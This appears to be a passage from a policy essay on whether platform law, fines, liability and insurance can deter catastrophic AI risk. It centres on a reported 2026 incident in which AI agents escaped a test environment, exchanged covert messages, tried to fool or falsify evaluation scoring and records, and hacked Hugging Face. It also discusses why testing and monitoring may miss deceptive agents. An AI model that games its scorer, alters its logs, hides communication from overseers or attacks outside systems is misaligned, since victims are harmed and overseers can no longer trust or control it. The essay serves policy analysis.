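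This assumption is the easiest to fix. California already requires large developers to share their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models with the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to METR. The EU could add a similar duty, although a law that supervises a laboratory with no customers is hardly platform regulation. The information also has to reach someone who can use it. Arnold and Llerena complain that some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about internal use, even though the federal government would have to handle a serious national security threat.

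### Harm is gradual, so rules can be corrected

The DSA's yearly cycle of assessment, mitigation and audit is a way of learning from mistakes. Although Meta's scam problem stayed about the same through four rounds, it can still be addressed in a fifth. An existential catastrophe could not be corrected in a later round.

In *Algorithmic Black Swans*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that this isn't possible for some AI risks. A "black swan" is an extreme event that is hard to predict and easy to explain afterwards, such as the 2008 financial crisis. AI may produce such events because a model's abilities can appear suddenly. Kolt cites a model that failed completely at logic and mathematics questions until its developers trained it for longer, after which it got nearly all of them right. Policymakers are also badly prepared, because conventional risk analysis leads them to dismiss risks that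 seem improbable or are hard to quantify.

A yearly review helps little with catastrophic risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose AI has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten years without one is then about 95%. If the yearly risk were ten times smaller, that chance would be about 99.5%. A regulator looking back on ten years without a catastrophe could hardly tell which of the two risks it had faced.

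Kolt proposes five principles. Regulators should explicitly aim to anticipate large-scale harm. They should use several strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason, prefer strategies that can expand quickly, and keep testing new ones. When they compare costs and benefits, they should give more weight to the worst outcomes. Legislators could write the last principle into the DSA fairly easily, since it already requires companies to consider how severe each risk is. But the principles are very general and do not specify how much extra weight the worst outcomes deserve. Kolt's criticism that EU proposals neglect general-purpose models is also out of date, because the AI Act now covers them.

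Near misses could partly make up for the missing evidence. According to Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026), some security experts had predicted that policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 American nuclear accident. The attack on Hugging Face may have been that accident. Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate it, warns in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it "might be the last one we get". The law can ensure that regulators hear about near misses, but it cannot guarantee that one will happen before a catastrophe.

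### The service carries other people's content

*What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* (Vykhrest, 2025) contrasts social media, which amplified what users posted, with frontier AI systems, which "generate, decide and act". Moderation relies on a delay between a post and most of its harm, during which someone can report the post and a moderator can remove it. When an AI agent breaks into a computer, there may be no such delay and no user to ban.

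The law is in one respect simpler for AI than for platforms. American platforms are mostly not liable for what users post, but legal experts largely agree that chatbots will not have the same protection, according to *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025). When an AI agent misbehaves on its own, its developer also has no user to blame.

Legislators tend to describe an AI agent's misconduct in words that fit people, which makes regulation harder. California, New York and Illinois all require developers to report some cases in which a model "uses deceptive techniques" against them. Arnold and Llerena point out that deception is hard to define if it depends on an agent's intentions, and that an agent that gets around its restrictions may just be using every available means to finish a task.

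The DSA can apply to an agent that acts through ChatGPT, but it has no system for tracing an agent back to its owner. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes one that would require autonomous agents to be registered and identifiable. This would be useful for ordinary commerce and for working out who owes compensation. It would help least with an escaped agent, which would have little reason to identify itself.

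### The company understands its own service

The DSA's duty to "identify, analyse and assess" risks works well against ignorance that a company can fix whenever it likes. Temu, for example, underestimated how many dangerous toys it sold, but it could have corrected its estimate by ordering some.

AI developers are ignorant in a deeper way, because no one can currently read the steps their models follow. Hadfield compares these models with an aircraft's autopilot software. If the autopilot fails, engineers can trace the failure to code that a person wrote. A model's developers write only the learning procedure, and a computer then finds the model's hundreds of billions of steps by trial and error. Hadfield's example is an experiment in which researchers trained a model on insecure computer code. It learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also began advising people unhappy with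 their spouse to hire a hitman. It is hard to see how a risk assessment could have listed that in advance.

OpenAI had a similar experience with the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that during one training run, agents increasingly probed their surroundings for hidden files and evaluation code, and training then reinforced this behaviour. The company found this when it reviewed its records after the attack.

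Legislators cannot create missing scientific knowledge by amending a law. They could make a company wait to launch until it knew more, but that would be a form of licensing.

### A regulator can check by inspecting data

The European Commission checks platforms by reading documents, searching databases and buying products. This works because testing a product, such as a phone charger, doesn't change how dangerous it is.

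Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, argue that testing probably won't reveal the dangerous tendencies of sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which choose actions by how well they serve a goal over a long period. Such an agent has an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, because people might interfere with its plan. If it is capable enough to recognise a test, it can behave well until the test is over. The testers could give it a real opportunity to misbehave, but that would make the test itself dangerous. Cohen and colleagues would therefore forbid developers to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and strictly control the resources needed to do so.

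Much depends on what counts as "sufficiently capable", and the July attack is evidence on both sides. OpenAI's tests did reveal dangerous behaviour, and some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. These agents evidently weren't good enough at hiding their behaviour or had no reason to hide it. However, the tests revealed this behaviour only because the agents attacked a real company. In the Washington Examiner's *Fears rise about models breaking containment following OpenAI hack into Hugging Face*, Berkeley professor Deirdre Mulligan asked what the risks are if there is no other way to set up such tests.

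The records may also be false. The most detailed outside account of the attack, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes agents researching how to edit or delete their own transcripts to fool the automated scorer, not human investigators. Roughly 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small-scale.

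Even if companies keep honest records, there may be too many to check. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that finding bad behaviour in one transcript is very different from monitoring millions and raising useful alarms. Suppose a company has ten million transcripts, of which 100 are dangerous. If a monitor catches 90 of them but also flags one in every 1,000 harmless transcripts, it will produce about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one alert in 100 will be real. METR had only about 1,300 transcripts, but they were so long that it relied heavily on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read them.

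Better inspection powers would solve part of this problem. The AI Office can already test a model itself, and legislators could require developers to keep logs where their agents cannot alter them. These measures should be enough for agents that leave accurate evidence of what they do. If Cohen and colleagues are right about more capable agents, no inspection power will work, and governments will have to decide whether to let companies build systems that nobody can check.

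### Withdrawing the service ends the harm

If a court blocks a social network, its feed stops harming people in that country, at least until they find a way around the block. Blocking an AI service is less likely to stop the harm, because copies of the model may remain on other people's computers, and someone who has already obtained a working recipe for a pathogen no longer needs the chatbot.

An agent may also undo the repair. In early July, OpenAI closed one of the security holes its agents had used and rebuilt the affected software, which also wiped the unauthorised message board the agents used to communicate. They had a new board by 8 July. Küsters concludes that fixing a particular weakness is no longer enough, because a system may find another route back. OpenAI did eventually stop the evaluation and quarantine the model, so switching a system off still works if the developer controls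 every copy and notices the problem in time.

Hadfield's main proposal would make withdrawal faster. Developers would have to register their most advanced models with the government, and commercial buyers would face penalties for using an unregistered one. A buyer's software might check the registration every time it sent the model a request. If regulators found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration and quickly halt the model's lawful commercial use. This clearly improves on the DSA's slow blocking procedure, but it would not stop a criminal with a downloaded copy. Hadfield also leaves open whether businesses would have to check registration when they use a model only internally.

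Restricting models can also weaken security. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack, the leading American models' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face used a Chinese open-weight model instead, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). A regulator that suspended a model during an attack might deprive the victims of a tool for defending themselves.

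*Governing Hyperobjects* goes much further, arguing that AI, like global warming, is too vast and spread out for regulation, which assumes that its objects are observable, bounded and controllable. It proposes relying instead on decentralised rules built into software. But it concedes that any single AI system is easy to isolate and regulate. Since only a few companies build frontier models, this concession undermines most of the argument as it applies to them. The comparison with global warming better fits a gradual transfer of power to AI.

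### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

In May and June 2026, OpenAI was training research models that it did not plan to release. Many of the models' agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but some found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet. In July, OpenAI tested several models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. It did not know that some of the tasks were impossible, and agents looked for ways to fool the scorer instead of giving up. According to METR, this led them to Hugging Face in search of information about how the scoring worked. This gained them nothing, because the scorer did not make the check they were trying to get around.

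The dates below come from OpenAI and from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices such messages and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff let the evaluation continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage |
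| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI detects suspicious activity, traces the attack to its own tests and says so publicly |

ChatGPT was not yet subject to the DSA's strictest duties in July. Suppose it had been, and OpenAI had complied with them all.

Before the attack, OpenAI would have assessed ChatGPT but not the unreleased model that was mainly responsible. An auditor could have given OpenAI a "positive" opinion in June without hearing about the message board.

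The DSA would have done almost nothing during the attack. It contains no general duty to report near misses, so OpenAI could have kept quiet about the June alert. The Commission could not have ordered temporary measures without knowing that something was wrong, and the break-in was over in about three days. Hugging Face, the victim, may have had more platform duties than the attacker, because it hosts data and models that other people upload.

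Afterwards, the Commission could have asked OpenAI what the incident meant for ChatGPT. OpenAI would presumably have given the answer reported in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026), that the incident affected no customer data, products or services. That would have left the Commission little basis for a fine, even if a fine were a good deterrent.

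Laws written for AI did only somewhat better. The three American state laws use the same four categories of reportable incident. Three of the categories require actual harm, such as bodily injury, according to Arnold and Llerena. The fourth covers deception, but only if it also shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, which a company may not know until after an investigation. In California, a reportable incident goes to the state within 15 days but not to the public, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

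Experts disagree about whether the AI Act's exemption for models not yet on the market covers the attack. Küsters thinks it probably does. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch, 2026) concludes that this attack was reportable but that future ones may not be. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Act does not apply during testing, but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market. This would let the Commission investigate, but the duty to prevent an escape would begin only after the escape. There may be a better argument for applying the Act. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* mentions that the exemption excludes tests under real-world conditions. A test that reaches the open internet arguably becomes one.

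Whether or not the law required it, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public knew, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

### What transfers from platform law

The DSA's procedures, such as outside audits, would have been more useful than its scope. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI after the attack. OpenAI was unusually open with them and shared more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. But it also set the dates they could examine, kept its own planned fixes out of scope, and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR admits that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its judgement calls while drafting. A DSA auditor does not need an invitation, because the law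 requires the audit and obliges the company to cooperate.

METR now wants independent investigations, which could take weeks or months, into the root causes of such incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Küsters points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on both test and commercial flights. The aviation model seems better than the DSA's yearly audit for finding out what went wrong, and the two could be used together.

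The DSA's requirement for compliance officers would also be worth copying. A very large service must have a compliance team that is independent of its operations and reports directly to top management. One OpenAI team saw the agents' messages in late May, but the leaders handling the July security incident did not know how significant the messages were. Someone whose job was to collect such reports might have connected the messages to the incident. That person would also have needed the authority to stop a test, since the staff who saw the June alert knew about the message board and let the evaluation run.

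Data access matters even more for AI than for platforms. Hadfield notes that researchers cannot reproduce the largest models, so governments know mostly what companies choose to disclose. The registry Hadfield proposes would collect information about each model's size, training data, tests and known risks, and keep it confidential within government. Access for outside researchers would have to be narrower than under the DSA, because a transcript of a successful attack shows others how to repeat it.

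Regular reassessment can also work for catastrophic risk if it happens more often. Only two months passed between the first message and the attack, so a yearly assessment could easily have missed the whole episode. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports that are not tied to release dates, partly because companies then have less reason to rush their assessments before a launch. They would reserve urgent reports for the most severe incidents.

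People who worked on platform safety think it has more to teach AI companies. Vykhrest, who used to work at TikTok, lists five lessons: put experts from outside technology on safety teams, build safety in from the start, be open about failures, prepare for unintended consequences, and involve the people a product may harm. Carozza and Nossel, who sit on the independent board that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, want AI companies to accept outside oversight that is properly funded and independent. They contrast this with OpenAI's mental health council, which gives non-binding advice and whose members all live in North America, apart from one Briton.

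Most of this advice concerns chatbots that mislead or hurt their users. It makes sense there, but consulting affected communities will do less to keep an agent inside its test environment. The lesson about openness applies best to catastrophic risk. Vykhrest recalls that platforms took years to set up a formal way of sharing information about terrorist content. AI developers should move faster, because one company's disclosure can help another find problems in its own models. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and discovered Claude's three break-ins.

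## Can fines, liability and insurance deter a catastrophe?

An audit can show a company that it is taking too much risk, but the company still needs a reason to stop. Fines and lawsuits are supposed to provide one by making a dangerous decision cost more than it earns. This works for many ordinary harms but mostly fails for catastrophes, and a small model shows why.

### A model of deterrence

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to skip a safeguard. Five quantities matter:

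- B, the amount the company saves by skipping it
- p, the probability of disaster that skipping it adds
- H, the harm the disaster would do to the world
- q, the probability that a regulator penalises the company for skipping it
- F, the largest fine the law allows

Skipping the safeguard adds expected harm of p × H, so society wants the safeguard whenever pH is greater than B. A company that cares only about money compares B with the fine it expects, so it adopts the safeguard only when qF is greater than B, however large the disaster would be.

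For example, a company with $50 billion in annual revenue would face a maximum fine, F, of $3 billion under a law that caps fines at 6% of revenue. In this example, the safeguard costs $2 billion, about two weeks of revenue. Skipping it adds a 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster, and the regulator penalises half of such breaches. The expected harm is $10 billion, five times the cost of the safeguard. But the expected fine is only $1.5 billion, so the company would skip the safeguard even if the disaster were ten times worse.

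The decision would change if the maximum fine exceeded 8% of revenue, or if the regulator penalised more than two-thirds of breaches. Neither seems impossible. But B grows when competition is fierce. If being first to market were worth $10 billion, a 6% fine would not deter a breach even if the regulator penalised every one.

The model leaves out some reasons for caution, such as the company's reputation, the consciences of its staff and their wish to stay alive. It also overstates the regulator's power to deter, because it assumes that every fine is the maximum and is imposed immediately. The largest DSA fine so far is €550 million, and the cases have taken years.

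### What the maximum fines would achieve

The table applies four laws' maximum fines to the same company. It ignores whether each law would actually require this safeguard.

| Law | Maximum fine | Maximum for this company | Expected fine if q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Online Safety Act | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue | $5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| DSA | 6% of worldwide turnover | $3 billion | $1.5 billion |
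| AI Act, for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | $1.5 billion | $750 million |
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million for one violation | $500,000 |

Only the British maximum fine would make the company adopt the $2 billion safeguard. The AI Act is Europe's law for frontier models, but its maximum fine would be too low even if the company were certain to pay it. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market is probably the better deterrent. If Europe provided a fifth of the company's revenue, three months without European sales would cost it $2.5 billion.

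California's fine equals about ten minutes of the company's revenue. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a tougher earlier bill, SB 1047, which focused on making companies liable for harm (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*). SB 53 dropped that focus. A fine as small as $1 million is a negligible penalty for risking a catastrophe, though it can still embarrass a company, and a finding that the company broke its own safety rules might help victims who later sue.

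Some bills in Congress would impose daily penalties. The FRONTIER Act would set them at up to $1 million per violation, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), its Democratic sponsor. The AI Kill Switch Act would allow up to $2 million a day, and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency shutdown order, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. The Kill Switch Act would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them.

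Daily penalties suit continuing breaches, but these amounts are low for the largest companies. A company with $50 billion in annual revenue takes in about $137 million a day. If most of that came from one model, the company could ignore a shutdown order, pay the $20 million daily penalty and keep most of the revenue. Openly defying the federal government would presumably have other consequences, and the bill would rely heavily on them.

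### Bankruptcy and extinction

Lawsuits seem to solve the main problem with fines, because damages rise with the harm. If courts always made a developer pay for the whole disaster, the amount it would expect to pay would equal the probability of a disaster times the harm it would cause, and the developer's financial interests would match society's.

But a company cannot pay more than it has. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this in 1986 as the "judgment-proof problem", after the legal term for a defendant too poor to pay what a court orders. He showed that such a defendant takes too little care because it ignores any harm beyond what it can pay for. AI companies are extremely rich, but they could not pay for a $10 trillion disaster.

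If the company in the model is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss from bankruptcy is only $1 billion, half the price of the safeguard and the same as in the earlier example of an early release. If victims had only an even chance of winning in court, the expected loss would fall to $500 million, a third of the expected DSA fine. So a $3 billion fine can deter the company more than the threat of bankruptcy, because the company may have to pay the fine even if no disaster happens.

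A company worth $1 trillion before a disaster would be worth far less by the time victims sought compensation. Its shareholders would lose their shares, but the law would normally protect their other property from victims' claims.

Liability cannot deter a company from risking extinction, because extinction would leave no victims to sue and no courts to hear them. The company would lose everything too, but this is true with or without a liability law, so the law adds no further incentive. Any fix therefore has to make companies pay before an extinction happens, or for smaller incidents.

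### Penalties before anyone is hurt

One solution is to fine companies for breaking a safety rule, such as failing to run a required test or secure a model's weights, even if no harm results. The fine can then be small enough for the company to pay and likely enough to worry it. This also works on overconfident companies. A developer that wrongly believes a disaster is impossible will ignore the threat of being sued over one, but it can still expect a fine for skipping a test.

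Writing the rule is difficult because legislators know less than developers about which safeguards work. If legislators let each company write its own safety plan, the company can choose to promise only what is easy. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, raises the concern that developers will focus on ticking the boxes that keep California's attorney general from proving a breach, rather than on making their systems safe.

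The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, a bipartisan House proposal, would rely on penalties of this kind. Its sponsors promise civil penalties for violations and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The announcement gives no penalty amounts, and it includes no new right for victims to sue and no requirement to carry insurance. The sponsors are still asking for comments on the text, so this could change.

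The proposal's most important feature for liability may, for now, be that it sets "a floor – not a ceiling" and would let states adopt stronger protections. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan is also reworking the FRONTIER Act so that it would override only weaker state laws. American liability law comes mostly from the states, so a federal law that displaced it could remove more deterrence than its own fines added. Rubenstein (2026) argues in *The Myth of Inevitability* that states may even have a moral duty to protect their citizens if Congress does not act.

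### Making it easier to sue

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim has to prove that the developer was careless and that the carelessness caused the harm. Both are hard to prove for AI because there are few settled standards of care for training a frontier model, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate companies by their spending, suggests a way around the first problem. He would let a case go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless if the model did something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect. The attack on Hugging Face seems likely to qualify, because a person who did the same thing could expect to be prosecuted.

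Several bills would also help victims sue. The AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products and let people bring product liability claims in federal court, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. Wu (2026) reported in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents harm them. The focus on third parties makes sense because victims may not be customers. Hugging Face, for example, was not OpenAI's customer in the evaluation that led to the attack. In a statement to Congress, the Institute for Law & AI predicted that existing law would work well in some respects but warned that in others it might penalise the wrong people or leave victims uncompensated. It added that courts might be slow to adapt because they can rule only on the cases in front of them.

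**Strict liability** goes further by making a developer pay even if it was careful. Courts have long applied it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has proposed a model state bill that would apply strict liability when frontier AI causes catastrophic harm (*AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, 2026). According to the institute's summary (2026), victims could bring class actions, and the state's attorney general could seek penalties. Developers could not force victims into private arbitration or use contracts to make their customers pay the damages.

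Strict liability could make a real difference for disasters whose damages a company can afford to pay. Suppose skipping a $2 billion safeguard adds a 1% chance of a blackout that does $300 billion of damage. If victims have to prove carelessness and win half the time, the company expects to pay $1.5 billion and skips the safeguard. If strict liability raises their chance of winning to 80%, the company expects to pay $2.4 billion and adopts the safeguard.

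Shavell's analysis implies that strict liability can deter larger disasters less than negligence does. Suppose the chance of a $10 trillion disaster is 0.3% without the safeguard and 0.2% with it, and the company is again worth $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the safeguard costs $2 billion but reduces the company's expected loss by only $1 billion, from $3 billion to $2 billion. Under negligence, a company that adopts the safeguard owes nothing if disaster strikes anyway, so the same $2 billion removes the whole $3 billion expected loss. The model bill would keep negligence claims available, but this would not restore the stronger incentive, because a careful company would still be strictly liable.

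The negligence rule works well only if courts can tell which safeguards a careful developer would have used. Courts often can't tell this for frontier AI, so strict liability may be the better rule overall. Strict liability also gives companies a reason to invent safeguards that no court has thought of.

Opponents object that strict liability would hold back innovation. The Institute for Law & AI commentary answers that it only makes developers pay for the harm they cause. This answer is good but incomplete, because developers don't collect all the benefits they create. A company that has to pay for all the harm might therefore abandon a product that does more good than harm. This objection is stronger for a medical model than for one that is unusually good at breaking into networks.

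Even under strict liability, a victim must prove causation. If someone released a pathogen after using two chatbots, a downloaded model and published papers, a victim would have to show which model helped and that the attacker would have failed without it. The downloaded model may have left no record, and the attacker may be dead. Causation should be easier to prove when an AI agent acts on its own, because the developer's logs may show each step, provided that nobody has altered them.

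Some legislators have tried to reduce liability instead. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect developers from lawsuits over "critical harms" if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) lists these harms as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, or the use of AI to develop weapons of mass destruction. A careless company that had published its reports would therefore not be liable for disasters of this scale. The public would get more information in return, but California already requires safety reports without granting immunity.

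### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a disaster too big for anyone to compensate. Punitive damages are money a court awards on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would use them to make companies pay for the risk of such a disaster. *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, also recommends expanding punitive damages to deal with uninsurable catastrophes.

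The idea is clever because small accidents are more common than disasters, and people survive to sue over them. Suppose skipping the $2 billion safeguard adds a 5% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, besides the 0.1% chance of a $10 trillion disaster. If a court awarded only compensation for the small accident, the company's expected cost would be $5 million. To make the company face the full $10 billion of expected harm, the court would have to award $200 billion after the small accident, since 5% of $200 billion is $10 billion. An award of just over $40 billion would make the safeguard worthwhile, and a company worth $1 trillion could pay either amount.

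American courts would be very unlikely to award such sums under current law. In 2003 the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. With compensation of $100 million, a punitive award of nine times that amount would bring the total to $1 billion and the company's expected cost to $50 million. Legislators could try to replace the award with a fine set by statute, but the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

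Even without that limit, a judge or jury would have to estimate how close the company came to disaster. After the Hugging Face attack, they would have had to decide how likely OpenAI's agents were to do something far worse. Experts' estimates might differ by a factor of 1,000, and the damages would differ by as much. The proposal also depends on a small accident happening first.

Liability, like a capability trigger, also gives companies a reason not to look for dangers. A developer that investigates a risk and documents it may be creating evidence for a future lawsuit against itself. Ramakrishnan finds this especially disturbing for frontier AI, whose risks are new and poorly understood, and thinks no change to liability rules can adequately fix it. Weil's proposal could make the problem worse, because a company facing a $200 billion bill for a small accident would have a strong incentive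 to hide it.

A duty to report incidents, backed by its own penalties, would help with accidents that a company already knows about. Lawmakers can also require companies to run particular tests, but they can't easily make them look for dangers that nobody has thought of yet.

### Compulsory insurance

The Institute for Law & AI also proposes compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI and strict liability for some AI harms. Insurance makes a company pay now for a distant risk. An insurer that has to cover the damage also has a reason to inspect companies, charge careful ones less and refuse to cover reckless ones.

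Mandatory insurance would work best for small companies. A start-up with $5 million in revenue can release a dangerous model knowing that a lawsuit could take almost nothing from it. If it had to buy insurance first, it would have to persuade an insurer that the model was safe. But without inspection, insurance can make a company less careful, because the insurer pays for its accidents.

Catastrophes are much harder to insure. An insurer can cover a million houses against fire because very few will burn down in the same year. A pandemic or the collapse of several power grids would bring claims from everywhere at once and bankrupt the insurer along with its customer. Insurers therefore limit what they will pay, which also limits the deterrent. With $50 billion of cover, a $2 billion safeguard that removes a 0.1% risk of disaster should lower the premium by only about $50 million. For the saving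 to match the safeguard's cost, the policy would have to cover $2 trillion, more than the combined capital of the world's reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers.

Insurers also have little basis for setting premiums. They normally use records of past claims, but no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. Smaller incidents are a weaker guide than they would be for cars, because next year's AI models may have new abilities. The Institute for Law & AI acknowledges that insurers would need new methods to quantify these risks. Until those methods exist, cautious insurers will probably exclude the worst outcomes from coverage, and others may charge too little in order to compete.

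The United States requires insurance for nuclear power, an industry with a small chance of a very large accident. Reactor operators must buy about $500 million of private cover for each site, and an industry pool pays for further damage up to a total of roughly $16 billion. Above that, the law limits the operators' liability and leaves Congress to decide what else to do for the victims. The scheme guarantees some compensation, but Congress never relied on it to keep reactors safe, and operators also need a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission before they can start a reactor.

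## What have governments done about catastrophic AI risk?

By December 2026, governments had produced a long list of AI laws, orders, voluntary agreements and declarations. Many of these are not binding, and half of the binding ones in the table below give officials no way to stop a dangerous model. No government licenses frontier AI models in quite the way the United States licenses nuclear reactors, which operators cannot start without a licence.

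| Measure | Does it bind companies? | Can an official stop a model under it? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes, on the EU market |
| US export controls, as used in June 2026 | Yes, on a disputed legal basis | Yes, for foreign users |
| US executive order of June 2026 | No | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | No | No |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, from January 2027 | No |
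| Illinois's SB 315 | Yes, from January 2027 | No |
| Testing by Britain's AI Security Institute | No | No |
| China's rules on generative AI | Yes | Yes, for public services |
| Summit declarations, UN scientific panel, US-China talks | No | No |

### The American order on reviewing models before release

President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026), told officials to end the measures that came from it.

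The Trump administration reconsidered in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the think tank CSIS, the White House briefly explored government review of the most capable models. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, talked of a process close to approval regulation, in which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

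The order that Trump signed on 2 June was much weaker. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer can choose together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered, using a classified test. The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

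The classified test measures only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that excelled at designing pathogens but was mediocre at hacking would not qualify, and the order doesn't mention loss of control. The focus on cyber capabilities is understandable in a response to Mythos, but it leaves out three of the four risks that signatories of the EU's Code of Practice must always assess.

Much of the rest of the order is about defence. It sets up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies can coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes, and it aims to get better security tools to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. This may be the more useful half of the order, because a repaired hospital network is safer whichever model an attacker uses, including a foreign one that no American official has reviewed.

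### How the government took two models offline

Ten days after the order, the government did stop two models, using a different law. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter under the export control rules, which normally cover things like advanced chips. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use Mythos or Fable, its two most powerful models. Anthropic said it could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

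The government acted after an American company told senior officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards. Without them, a user could use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that Anthropic replied that the weaknesses were minor and that other companies' models had them too. Both sides could have been right, since a common weakness matters more in a model that is better at hacking. But the government did not initially publish the letter or its reasons, so outsiders could not tell.

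On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic's foreign staff and a list of approved organisations use Mythos again. The second letter said that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for releases, but it did not say what these were (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Four days later Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls, and the company restored access to Fable worldwide (Fortune, 2026).

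This is the fastest action any Western government has taken against a frontier model. Anthropic switched the models off the same day it announced the order, whereas a typical DSA investigation takes a year and a half or more.

The legal basis is shaky, however. Mayer Brown identifies several problems:

- Export law covers technology that is necessary to develop, produce or use some other controlled item. The letter did not name any such item.
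- The Commerce Department had treated the use of software over the internet as something other than an export. It published advisory opinions to this effect in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and companies relied on them.
- Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. That would be unnecessary if the department already had it.
- One of the rules the letter cited concerns military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia. The letter applied to every foreigner in the world.

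An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the letter. Because the government has relaxed the controls, a court may decide there is nothing left to rule on. If it does, the next company to receive such a letter would face the same uncertainty.

Even if the courts accepted this use of export law, it would be poorly suited to catastrophic risk. It restricts who may use a model, so Anthropic's American staff could have kept running Mythos or training its successor. A user's nationality has little bearing on whether a model escapes its developer's control. The letter's one advantage over most AI laws is that it restricted use within the company, by covering foreign employees.

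It also depended on the discretion of one cabinet member. In February the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company tried to limit military uses of its Claude models. Just Security notes that some people suspected the government of singling Anthropic out again. There is no public evidence either way. A published standard that applied to every developer would have made the suspicion much easier to dismiss.

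### Voluntary review in practice

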